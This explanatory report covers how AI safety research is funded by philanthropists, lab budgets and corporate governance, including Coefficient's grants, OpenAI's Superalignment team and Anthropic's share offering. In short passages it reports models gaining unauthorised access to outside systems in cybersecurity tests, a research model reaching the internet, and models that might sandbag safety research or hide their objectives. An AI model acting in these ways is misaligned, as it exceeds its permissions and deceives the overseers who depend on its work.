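Resolution is a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, roughly four times what the British-led Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

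Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. It plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work, with researchers directing and checking them. It says it aims to make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or to "find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard".

That second possibility is the grant's most tolerant feature, because a team that spends the money and shows convincingly that a promising approach cannot work will have done part of what it set out to do. Resolution's announcement also lists no research result that the team must produce to keep the base. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, so the team can support ideas that its own members would not pursue. It also pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities,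 though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Better pay makes it less costly for a researcher to leave a secure job for a doubtful project.

The other $52 million is an unusual form of staged financing. A venture capitalist makes the second payment after good news about the project, whereas Coefficient makes it if Resolution has hired enough people and needs the computers. A team whose theory is going badly could therefore qualify, while one that solved its problem with eight people might not. If there is a 40% chance that Resolution cannot use the extra money, the condition saves Coefficient about $21 million on average. It protects Coefficient against paying for capacity that Resolution cannot use, but hardly at all against the research turning out to be mistaken.

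Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources "once we demonstrate success". If Resolution finds mainly obstacles, it will have met the terms of this grant but will have a harder time getting the next one. Whether Coefficient renews its support in that case will be much better evidence of its tolerance for failure than anything in the current agreement.

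The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient has moved even faster, approving $10 million in 12 days to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Quick decisions spare researchers months of uncertainty and paperwork, but they leave less time to find someone who thinks the plan is a bad idea. Committing $160 million justified a few more weeks of hostile questions, unless the team would have broken up in the meantime.

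### When a patient donor expects powerful AI soon

A foundation has no investors waiting for a return, so it could in principle wait thirty years for a result. But a donor who expects very powerful AI within a few years still has a deadline, because a safety method developed too late may be useless.

In a simple model, powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a safety result has value only if it comes before powerful AI does. The last column below shows how much more valuable a seven-year project's result would have to be than a two-year project's for the two projects to be equally worth funding, if both cost the same and are equally likely to work.

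| Yearly chance of arrival | Two-year result comes in time | Seven-year result comes in time | Extra value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 70% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 81% | 48% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 64% | 21% | 3.1 times |
| 30% | 49% | 8% | 5.9 times |

At 20% a year, the interpretability project's 15% chance of success becomes a 3% chance of succeeding in time. The donor's belief works like a required rate of return. A donor who puts the yearly chance at 20% discounts the future as heavily as an investor who demands 25% a year. Venture investors typically want 12 to 15%, so a donor who puts the chance above about 13% discounts the future more heavily than they do.

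The assumption that late results are worthless is too strong. Powerful AI might arrive gradually, leaving time to apply a method that is finished late, and a half-finished project might help the people who have to improvise. AI could also speed up the research. If AI systems let the interpretability team work three times as fast, seven years of work would take a little over two. Resolution is betting on a similar speedup in alignment theory, where it thinks AI systems can now make real progress.

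Coefficient hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects it sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it arrives late. One team plans specifically for arrival within a few years, and the other AI teams plan for a range of dates. However, Coefficient's recent large grants are fairly short. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. If the interpretability team received three-year grants with the 80% chance of renewal assumed for public agencies, its overall chance of success would be a little under 10%, somewhat better than with the agencies' shorter awards.

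Fear of imminent AI is only part of the reason for the hurry. Coefficient also expects a large increase in philanthropic money and wants organisations to have time to hire and plan so that they are ready to use it. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives much the same reason for accelerating Coefficient's donations to global health. Charities that distribute malaria nets are also receiving money faster, though their work has no AI-related deadline.

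### When the funder fails

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a donor's support ending because the donor itself failed. The fund was financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It began giving in early 2022 and soon became one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund stopped paying, and some recipients had to return money they had received.

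The 2026 dataset lists about $160 million in pledges and $18.7 million paid. Comparing the two overstates the gap, because the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics, and the smaller figure covers only the AI safety grants that the compiler could identify by name. A broader estimate of the AI safety grants is about $32 million. Whatever the size of the gap, people had hired staff and left jobs because of promises the fund could no longer keep.

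Tolerance for failed research would not have helped FTX's grantees. A nonprofit that had received $400,000 of a promised $1 million and spent $300,000 of it would lose the unpaid $600,000 and might also owe $400,000 to FTX's creditors. It would be in a similar position to a Chinese founder facing a buyback claim, although it had not missed any target. The creditors also had a strong moral case, since much of the money belonged to FTX's customers.

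Redwood Research had received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million the same year, and Redwood is now one of Coefficient's largest grantees in AI safety. A second donor can keep an organisation running. If a donor has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, an organisation that depends on it has a 30% chance of losing it within seven years. With two such donors whose risks are independent, the chance of losing both in that time is about 9%.

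### A few connected fortunes

Independent funders are hard to find in AI safety. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that studies robustness and deception in AI systems, obtained its 2025 commitments from five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and an industry safety fund. FAR.AI hopes that diverse funding will protect its independence and help it survive changes in donors' priorities. But some of these funders are connected. Open Philanthropy provided $55 million to found the Georgetown centre, and Moskovitz has since joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a donor. The industry fund also seems to be winding down. Having five supporters is certainly safer than having one, but these five offer less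 protection than five lasting, unrelated funders would.

Much of the new money will come from the AI industry. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If 1% of the estimated $370 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion, though donors would presumably spend it over many years.

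Very little of this money has a stated connection to safety research yet. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its examples of possible uses are large donations to traditional charities, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says safety and interpretability research has commercial as well as public value, so it keeps that work inside the company.

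The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same handful of companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. If those companies lose value, donations and internal safety budgets could therefore shrink together. The funding also threatens evaluators' independence, because an evaluator that publishes a serious fault in Anthropic's newest model might reduce its own donors' wealth. Most such donors would probably want the fault published anyway, but the evaluator's director has to consider that one might not.

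A donor can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to failure. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the unpaid part of a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Many people may agree with that decision, but it shows researchers that a private funder may judge them on more than their research.

### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. In 2026, it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million.

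Investigating an unknown pair of researchers who want $200,000 can take as long as renewing a well-known organisation's grant for $20 million. A busy grantmaker will tend to choose the renewal, even though the pair's work may be more exploratory. This pushes a funder towards large grants. The funder's main public list of AI grants contains 189 from 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 from the first ten months of 2026, averaging $3.2 million. The real increase is larger, since the list omits the grant to Resolution.

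A shortage of staff also makes it harder for a funder to tolerate honest failure without tolerating careless work. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the notes and talk to the researchers. A funder without time for this may renew every grant, or drop anyone without an obvious success.

Critics have asked why millions should go unspent when several respected organisations could use more money. They note that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who recommend millions of dollars in grants after a month or two of work. Coefficient's staff have replied that some of these organisations want to depend on it less, that others would not use extra money well enough to meet its bar, and that some are waiting in the queue. Staff add that they spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes longer than answering applications.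 The point about finding founders is convincing, but the queue seems to be the problem the critics were describing.

Delegating grant decisions is a partial solution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets around 40 people approve quick grants from personal budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, nearly all of them in 2026. Grants this small can pay for a few weeks of testing an odd idea, and many independent judges are less likely to share a blind spot. But the grants are too small to support seven years of interpretability research, so a project that starts this way will eventually have to persuade one of the large donors to fund it.

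### Why Coefficient gives away its shares

An ordinary philanthropic investor can sell its shares in a successful company and spend the profit on more grants. Coefficient gives up that income from AI and biosecurity companies by donating its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the transfer will be immediate, and by default Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, will not keep a financial interest either.

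Coefficient gives away the shares because it works on AI policy. If it owned part of a company that tests AI models and also paid for research recommending that governments require such tests, a new law could raise the value of its shares. Even if its staff were sincere, opponents of the law could say that Coefficient stood to profit from it. Giving away the shares costs Coefficient some future income but makes its advice more credible.

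A higher share price adds nothing to Coefficient's own budget, so Coefficient can treat an investment in a company like a grant and judge it by the safety work. The company's other investors may still press for sales.

The separation isn't perfect. Coefficient also plans to give very large sums to fight malaria, so if the shares became valuable, the Against Malaria Foundation would need less of its money. Coefficient therefore still has an interest in the shares' value, though a much weaker one than an owner would have. "By default" also allows exceptions, and grantmakers who have publicly backed a company will want it to succeed whoever owns it.

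The policy covers shares that Coefficient acquires by investing, but not the wealth that funds other donations. The OpenAI Foundation will fund AI safety while much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and Anthropic's co-founders will be in a similar position until they sell or give away their Anthropic shares. The Astralis Foundation is stricter and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This protects its independence but excludes many of the people who will soon have the most money to donate.

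## Corporate labs and commitments to fund safety

AI companies can fund safety research without requiring researchers to apply for grants or the results to have a buyer, but their managers can also stop the funding at any time. A donor who has signed a three-year grant will normally pay for all three years, while a company's safety team has only its employer's word that it will still have computing power next year.

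### How a lab divides its budget

A safety team needs salaries and compute, meaning time on the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Compute is usually harder to get, because a lab can use the same processors to test a safety method, train its next model or serve paying customers. Executives divide compute between teams and adjust the shares as their plans change. The board can question them or replace the chief executive, but it doesn't normally decide which experiments run from week to week.

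A team can therefore lose most of its budget without anybody announcing a cut. Its requests may wait behind a product launch, or its allocation may stay the same while the company grows tenfold. Suppose managers review compute every quarter, and the seven-year interpretability project has a 95% chance of keeping what it needs each time. Its chance of getting through all 27 reviews is about 25%. A team on one-year public grants, with an 80% chance of renewal each year, would have about the same chance of lasting seven years.

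Safety projects also start these reviews at a disadvantage because much of their benefit goes to rivals and the public, while the company keeps the income from its products.

### Why a lab might still be the best place

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how AI research has moved from universities to private labs, which have the data, compute and engineers. A university team can study sandbagging in a model whose weights are public, but it cannot examine the internals of the strongest models at OpenAI or Anthropic without the company's permission. This access matters if the worst problems appear only in the strongest models, a possibility that Anthropic gave as a main reason for its existence in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

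A lab can also apply its safety research to its own models. An outside team that finds a way to detect sandbagging has to persuade developers to adopt it, whereas a team inside a lab works alongside the people training the next model.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If this speeds up slow projects, the labs with the best models will benefit most. But Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine the work, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives. A lab that relies on AI researchers would badly need a way to detect sandbagging, because a model could do poor safety research on purpose.

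Anthropic's founders go further and hold that safety and commercial success go together. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Part of this is plausible, since customers do pay for reliable products. The rest is hard to test. If leading in technology counts as a contribution to safety, almost any amount of capability research can be justified on safety grounds, and a manager cannot decide how much safety research is enough.

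### Competition and investors

The usual worry about competition is that each lab would prefer everyone to be careful but fears falling behind if it is careful alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could test each other's models, share accident reports, pool compute for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Pooling compute would help with projects that no developer would pay for alone.

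American competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause in AI development, because an agreement between rivals to pause may look like an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter cooperation. This may explain why labs have not agreed to pause together, but a lab needs nobody's permission to fund its own interpretability team, so competition law doesn't explain why it would underfund one.

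Anthropic can afford the salaries for long-term safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion in cash. Employing twenty interpretability researchers at $1 million each a year would cost $140 million over seven years, about 0.1% of that cash. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

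*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic must make some of these payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A company in that position has to keep its models competitive even if no shareholder complains about the safety budget. Investors can also have influence without votes. In a staff memo that Wired published in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that investors who might put in more money later can gain "some soft power".

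### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for long-horizon safety research. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort, while acknowledging that the effort might not succeed.

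OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the start, so the team's share could shrink as the company's total grew. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 7% of it after one year, 2% after two, and a quarter of 1% after four. OpenAI could have kept its promise as worded and still have spent a tiny share of its compute on the team by the end.

The team made a reasonable start in a few months. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied a version of the problem people will face in supervising systems that know more than they do. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of the human supervisor and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on its answers, many of which were wrong. With one adjustment to the training, GPT-4 did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, a model between the two in ability. The method was promising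 but incomplete, because GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor without reaching its own full ability.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and within days OpenAI dissolved their team, less than a year into its planned four years.

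Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never came close to providing 20%. Team members had not known how to calculate the figure, which could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little at first and most in the fourth year.

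OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups and said the work would continue across the company. Safety researchers who sit with the engineers may have more effect on the product, but the move also left no separate budget for anyone to check. OpenAI closed two more teams with related missions, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Those teams worked largely on policy and on explaining OpenAI's mission, so their closure is weaker evidence about technical research.

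The research had not failed, so this was not a failure of tolerance, though it is often described as one. The lab announced a long horizon but acted on a short one. The researchers did well afterward. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. When rival labs compete for people with these skills, a researcher's career can continue after a project ends, even if the employer that ended it has no tolerance for failure. A less famous researcher, or one whose subject interests only one lab, can't count on this.

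### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment concerned capability research. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic takes a similar position in its share-offering documents. Mowshowitz interprets them to mean that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

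Kaplan's argument is serious. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will build the most capable systems, and the careful one may lose the revenue that pays for its safety team. But Anthropic made the promise for exactly this situation, because a commitment to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company.

A pause rule, under which a company commits not to release a model without a certain safeguard, lets the company capture some of the benefit of safety research that would otherwise spill over to others. Suppose the model would earn $1 billion a month. Research that delivers the safeguard a month sooner is then worth $1 billion to the company, even if every rival copies the method. Without the rule, the company would release the model either way and would need another reason to fund the research.

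That incentive was always stronger for research that could produce results soon. A safeguard needed for the next release would get money quickly, but a seven-year project could not shorten a delay expected next spring. Dropping the commitment probably weakened the case for medium-term work on safeguards more than the case for alignment theory, which had little commercial justification to begin with.

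### A duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, states that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

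This legally protects directors who spend on safety at shareholders' expense. It doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount, and directors who cut the interpretability budget to build a better model could argue that they had balanced the interests differently. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public who fear a dangerous model cannot. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raises the possibility that some investors will still value the shares less because of the company's status, which would make safety spending slightly more expensive to finance.

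### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose a majority of its board. They serve one-year terms, elect their own successors after consulting the company, and can ask it for information.

The trustees can influence safety funding only indirectly. If they thought the safety teams needed more compute, they could raise it with management or elect directors who agreed, but they could not allocate it themselves. Like the board, they must combine profit with the mission. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class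 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given their careers.

Vacancies further weaken the trust's influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that in early October 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

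Investors could also end the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter consider this a strength. Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will stop short of doing anything extreme.

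Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians with too much freedom can harm both investors and the cause they are meant to protect, and they interpret the 2023 crisis at OpenAI the same way.

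Only three companies have tried such an arrangement, so the evidence is thin. A trust that avoids confrontation because investors might abolish it would be of little use in a dispute over safety. Outsiders also could not check the exact terms. After finding no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in October.

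### Who gained control in the share offering

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026 and was due to start trading in the week of 17 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week in key test* (2026). The offering gives a company owned by the seven founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote it on those matters. The trust still elects a majority of the directors.

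This protects the founders from impatient stock market investors. The founders' pledged donations would not weaken this protection because, as Lichtenberg reports, each founder could give away 98% of their shares without losing their say over the special share. The special share lapses if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

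The offering also seems to change who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the documents as giving that power to the founders together with the employees, who receive a special class of share with votes on a few matters. If so, the title of Gioino's June article is out of date, because Wall Street cannot veto the safety mission by itself, though the founders, who run the company, can if the employees agree.

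Whether founders' voting control is good for long-horizon research depends on the founders. They can ignore shareholders who want to close a slow project, which few chief executives of listed companies can do, and many of their employees care about safety. But founders who decide that winning the AI race is the best way to protect humanity would face little resistance. Voting control also doesn't provide money for compute, so if customers leave for a better model, the founders will have to choose between projects even though no shareholder can force them to.

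### Warnings to investors

The risk section of Anthropic's filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills' count. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also said that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, whose capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures.

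Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding something. Even warnings as striking as these do not commit a company to spend money on the problem. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also describes the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who believes that will want compute to go to research that advances this goal. Some safety work fits the plan, because a lab cannot safely hand its research to models it doesn't trust, but theoretical work that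 might produce results in ten years does not.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic. OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025, and the Foundation kept the right to appoint every director.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | A majority | All of them |
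| Power over safety decisions | Through the directors it elects | A veto, held by its safety committee |
| Financial interest in the company | None | A large shareholding |
| Overlap with the company | Trustees are separate from the board | Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Who could weaken it | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, if state attorneys general agree |

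OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California require its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. This rule is unusually strong. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' profits.

In practice, the overlap between the company's directors and the Foundation's undermines much of the Foundation's oversight. A director who has approved a release as a member of the company's board is unlikely to veto it on behalf of the Foundation. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

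A veto is also poorly suited to funding exploratory research. The safety committee can stop a dangerous release, but no release depends on whether someone is working on alignment theory, so the committee has nothing to veto when that work loses its compute. The Foundation could fund such research itself through the grants discussed under philanthropy, but it would then be acting as a donor.

### An eleven-day pause

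OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before staff can use a research model, and again before the model is released, OpenAI reviews a safety case, an argument with evidence that the step is safe.

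Eleven days is about 3% of a year's training time, a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders will delay capability research when something has visibly gone wrong. They also had strong self-interested reasons to do so, since a model that escaped and damaged other people's computers would have been a legal and commercial disaster.

The pause is poor evidence about long-horizon research. Engineers knew what had happened, could work out how to prevent it, and could test the fix within days, so nobody had to wait years to learn whether the money was well spent. Some of the new requirements may still help slower research. If a safety case for a future model has to show that the model isn't sandbagging, and no method can show this, managers will have a reason to fund the search for one.

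### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

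Removing the material before training made particular sense because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can easily retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Teaching it things it never learned takes more work, though a skilled attacker could collect the missing material and do so.

Few safety measures have such a clear drawback, and a company that sells to programmers had reason to want the higher score. But a model that scores 81% is still very capable at hacking, and Moonshot was applying a known method to a current product. It could measure the result as soon as training finished, and it was not risking years of exploratory research that might produce nothing.

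### How much of a lab's work is safety research

Companies seldom publish what share of their labs' staff or compute goes to safety, so most outside estimates rely on papers or former employees.

It is hard to define which papers count as safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five American-owned companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. They found that corporate research increasingly focused on pre-release alignment and testing and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

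This finding is less damning for the labs than it sounds, because alignment and evaluations are both safety research, and a company that studies them before release is working on problems it may be unable to fix later. But "alignment" here covers both theory about future systems and training that makes the current chatbot more pleasant to use, so even when the labs publish many alignment papers, almost all of them could be about the latter.

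*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, an average of less than one a month per company. The labs published little or nothing on the safety of many AI systems interacting, on designing systems to be safe from the outset, or on deliberately building misaligned models to study them. Delaney and colleagues did not expect commercial incentives to fill these gaps. Anthropic has since published prominent work on deliberately misaligned models, so such a survey dates quickly, and incentives may be less decisive than they thought.

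Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one person's count at one company, and it uses a narrow definition of safety work. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research, because a team of ten people with a large compute budget could soon do more than a hundred people without one.

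Comparisons between countries are weaker still. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety, and that roughly 40% of the safety papers had American authors, 18% European and 12% Chinese. Those figures end in 2022 and include universities, so they don't measure how much work companies do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, grades companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received between C and C+, while the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received D or lower, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. The index rewards disclosure, so a company that did good safety work privately would score badly, and it left out Mistral, the leading European developer. Google DeepMind has an American owner but does much of its work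 in London, so the amount of safety research counted as European depends partly on whether labs are classified by location or by owner.

All these measures miss the safety research that labs keep private, for good reasons and bad, and none separates a project that might take seven years from one that a team finished in a month. They also leave out the projects a lab stopped, which would show its tolerance for failure. A lab could fill this gap with little effort by publishing each year how much compute its long-horizon safety teams requested and received, and what happened to the people on cancelled projects.

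### Money for researchers outside

Companies also fund safety research outside their own labs, where their managers can't reassign the processors to a product launch. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the fund supports independent research.

The fund now appears to be winding down. Its starting sum equals about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, if revenue was $16.8 billion as Mowshowitz reports. The companies could easily have afforded to continue it indefinitely, so they probably lacked interest rather than money. They may also prefer other channels. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of Britain's Alignment Project, according to Manifund, and OpenAI announced $7.5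 million for it in February 2026.

In December 2023, OpenAI had also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers through its Superalignment team, in partnership with Eric Schmidt. OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. Researchers who had already received their money could continue their work, an advantage over colleagues inside the company, but they had nobody to ask for a second grant.

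Nvidia pledged compute to British safety research in 2026. Because Nvidia makes the processors, the gift costs it less than a university would pay for the same computing time. Nvidia also sells to nearly every developer, so it would lose business if an accident caused by any company turned the public against AI. It therefore has a reason to support safety methods that all its customers can use, but it has a far larger interest in selling them processors for capability research.

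Donated compute suits work that requires many experiments on large models, including much interpretability research. It does little for alignment theorists, who mainly need salaries. University teams could not use it to examine the most capable models unless the developers also gave them access to the weights.
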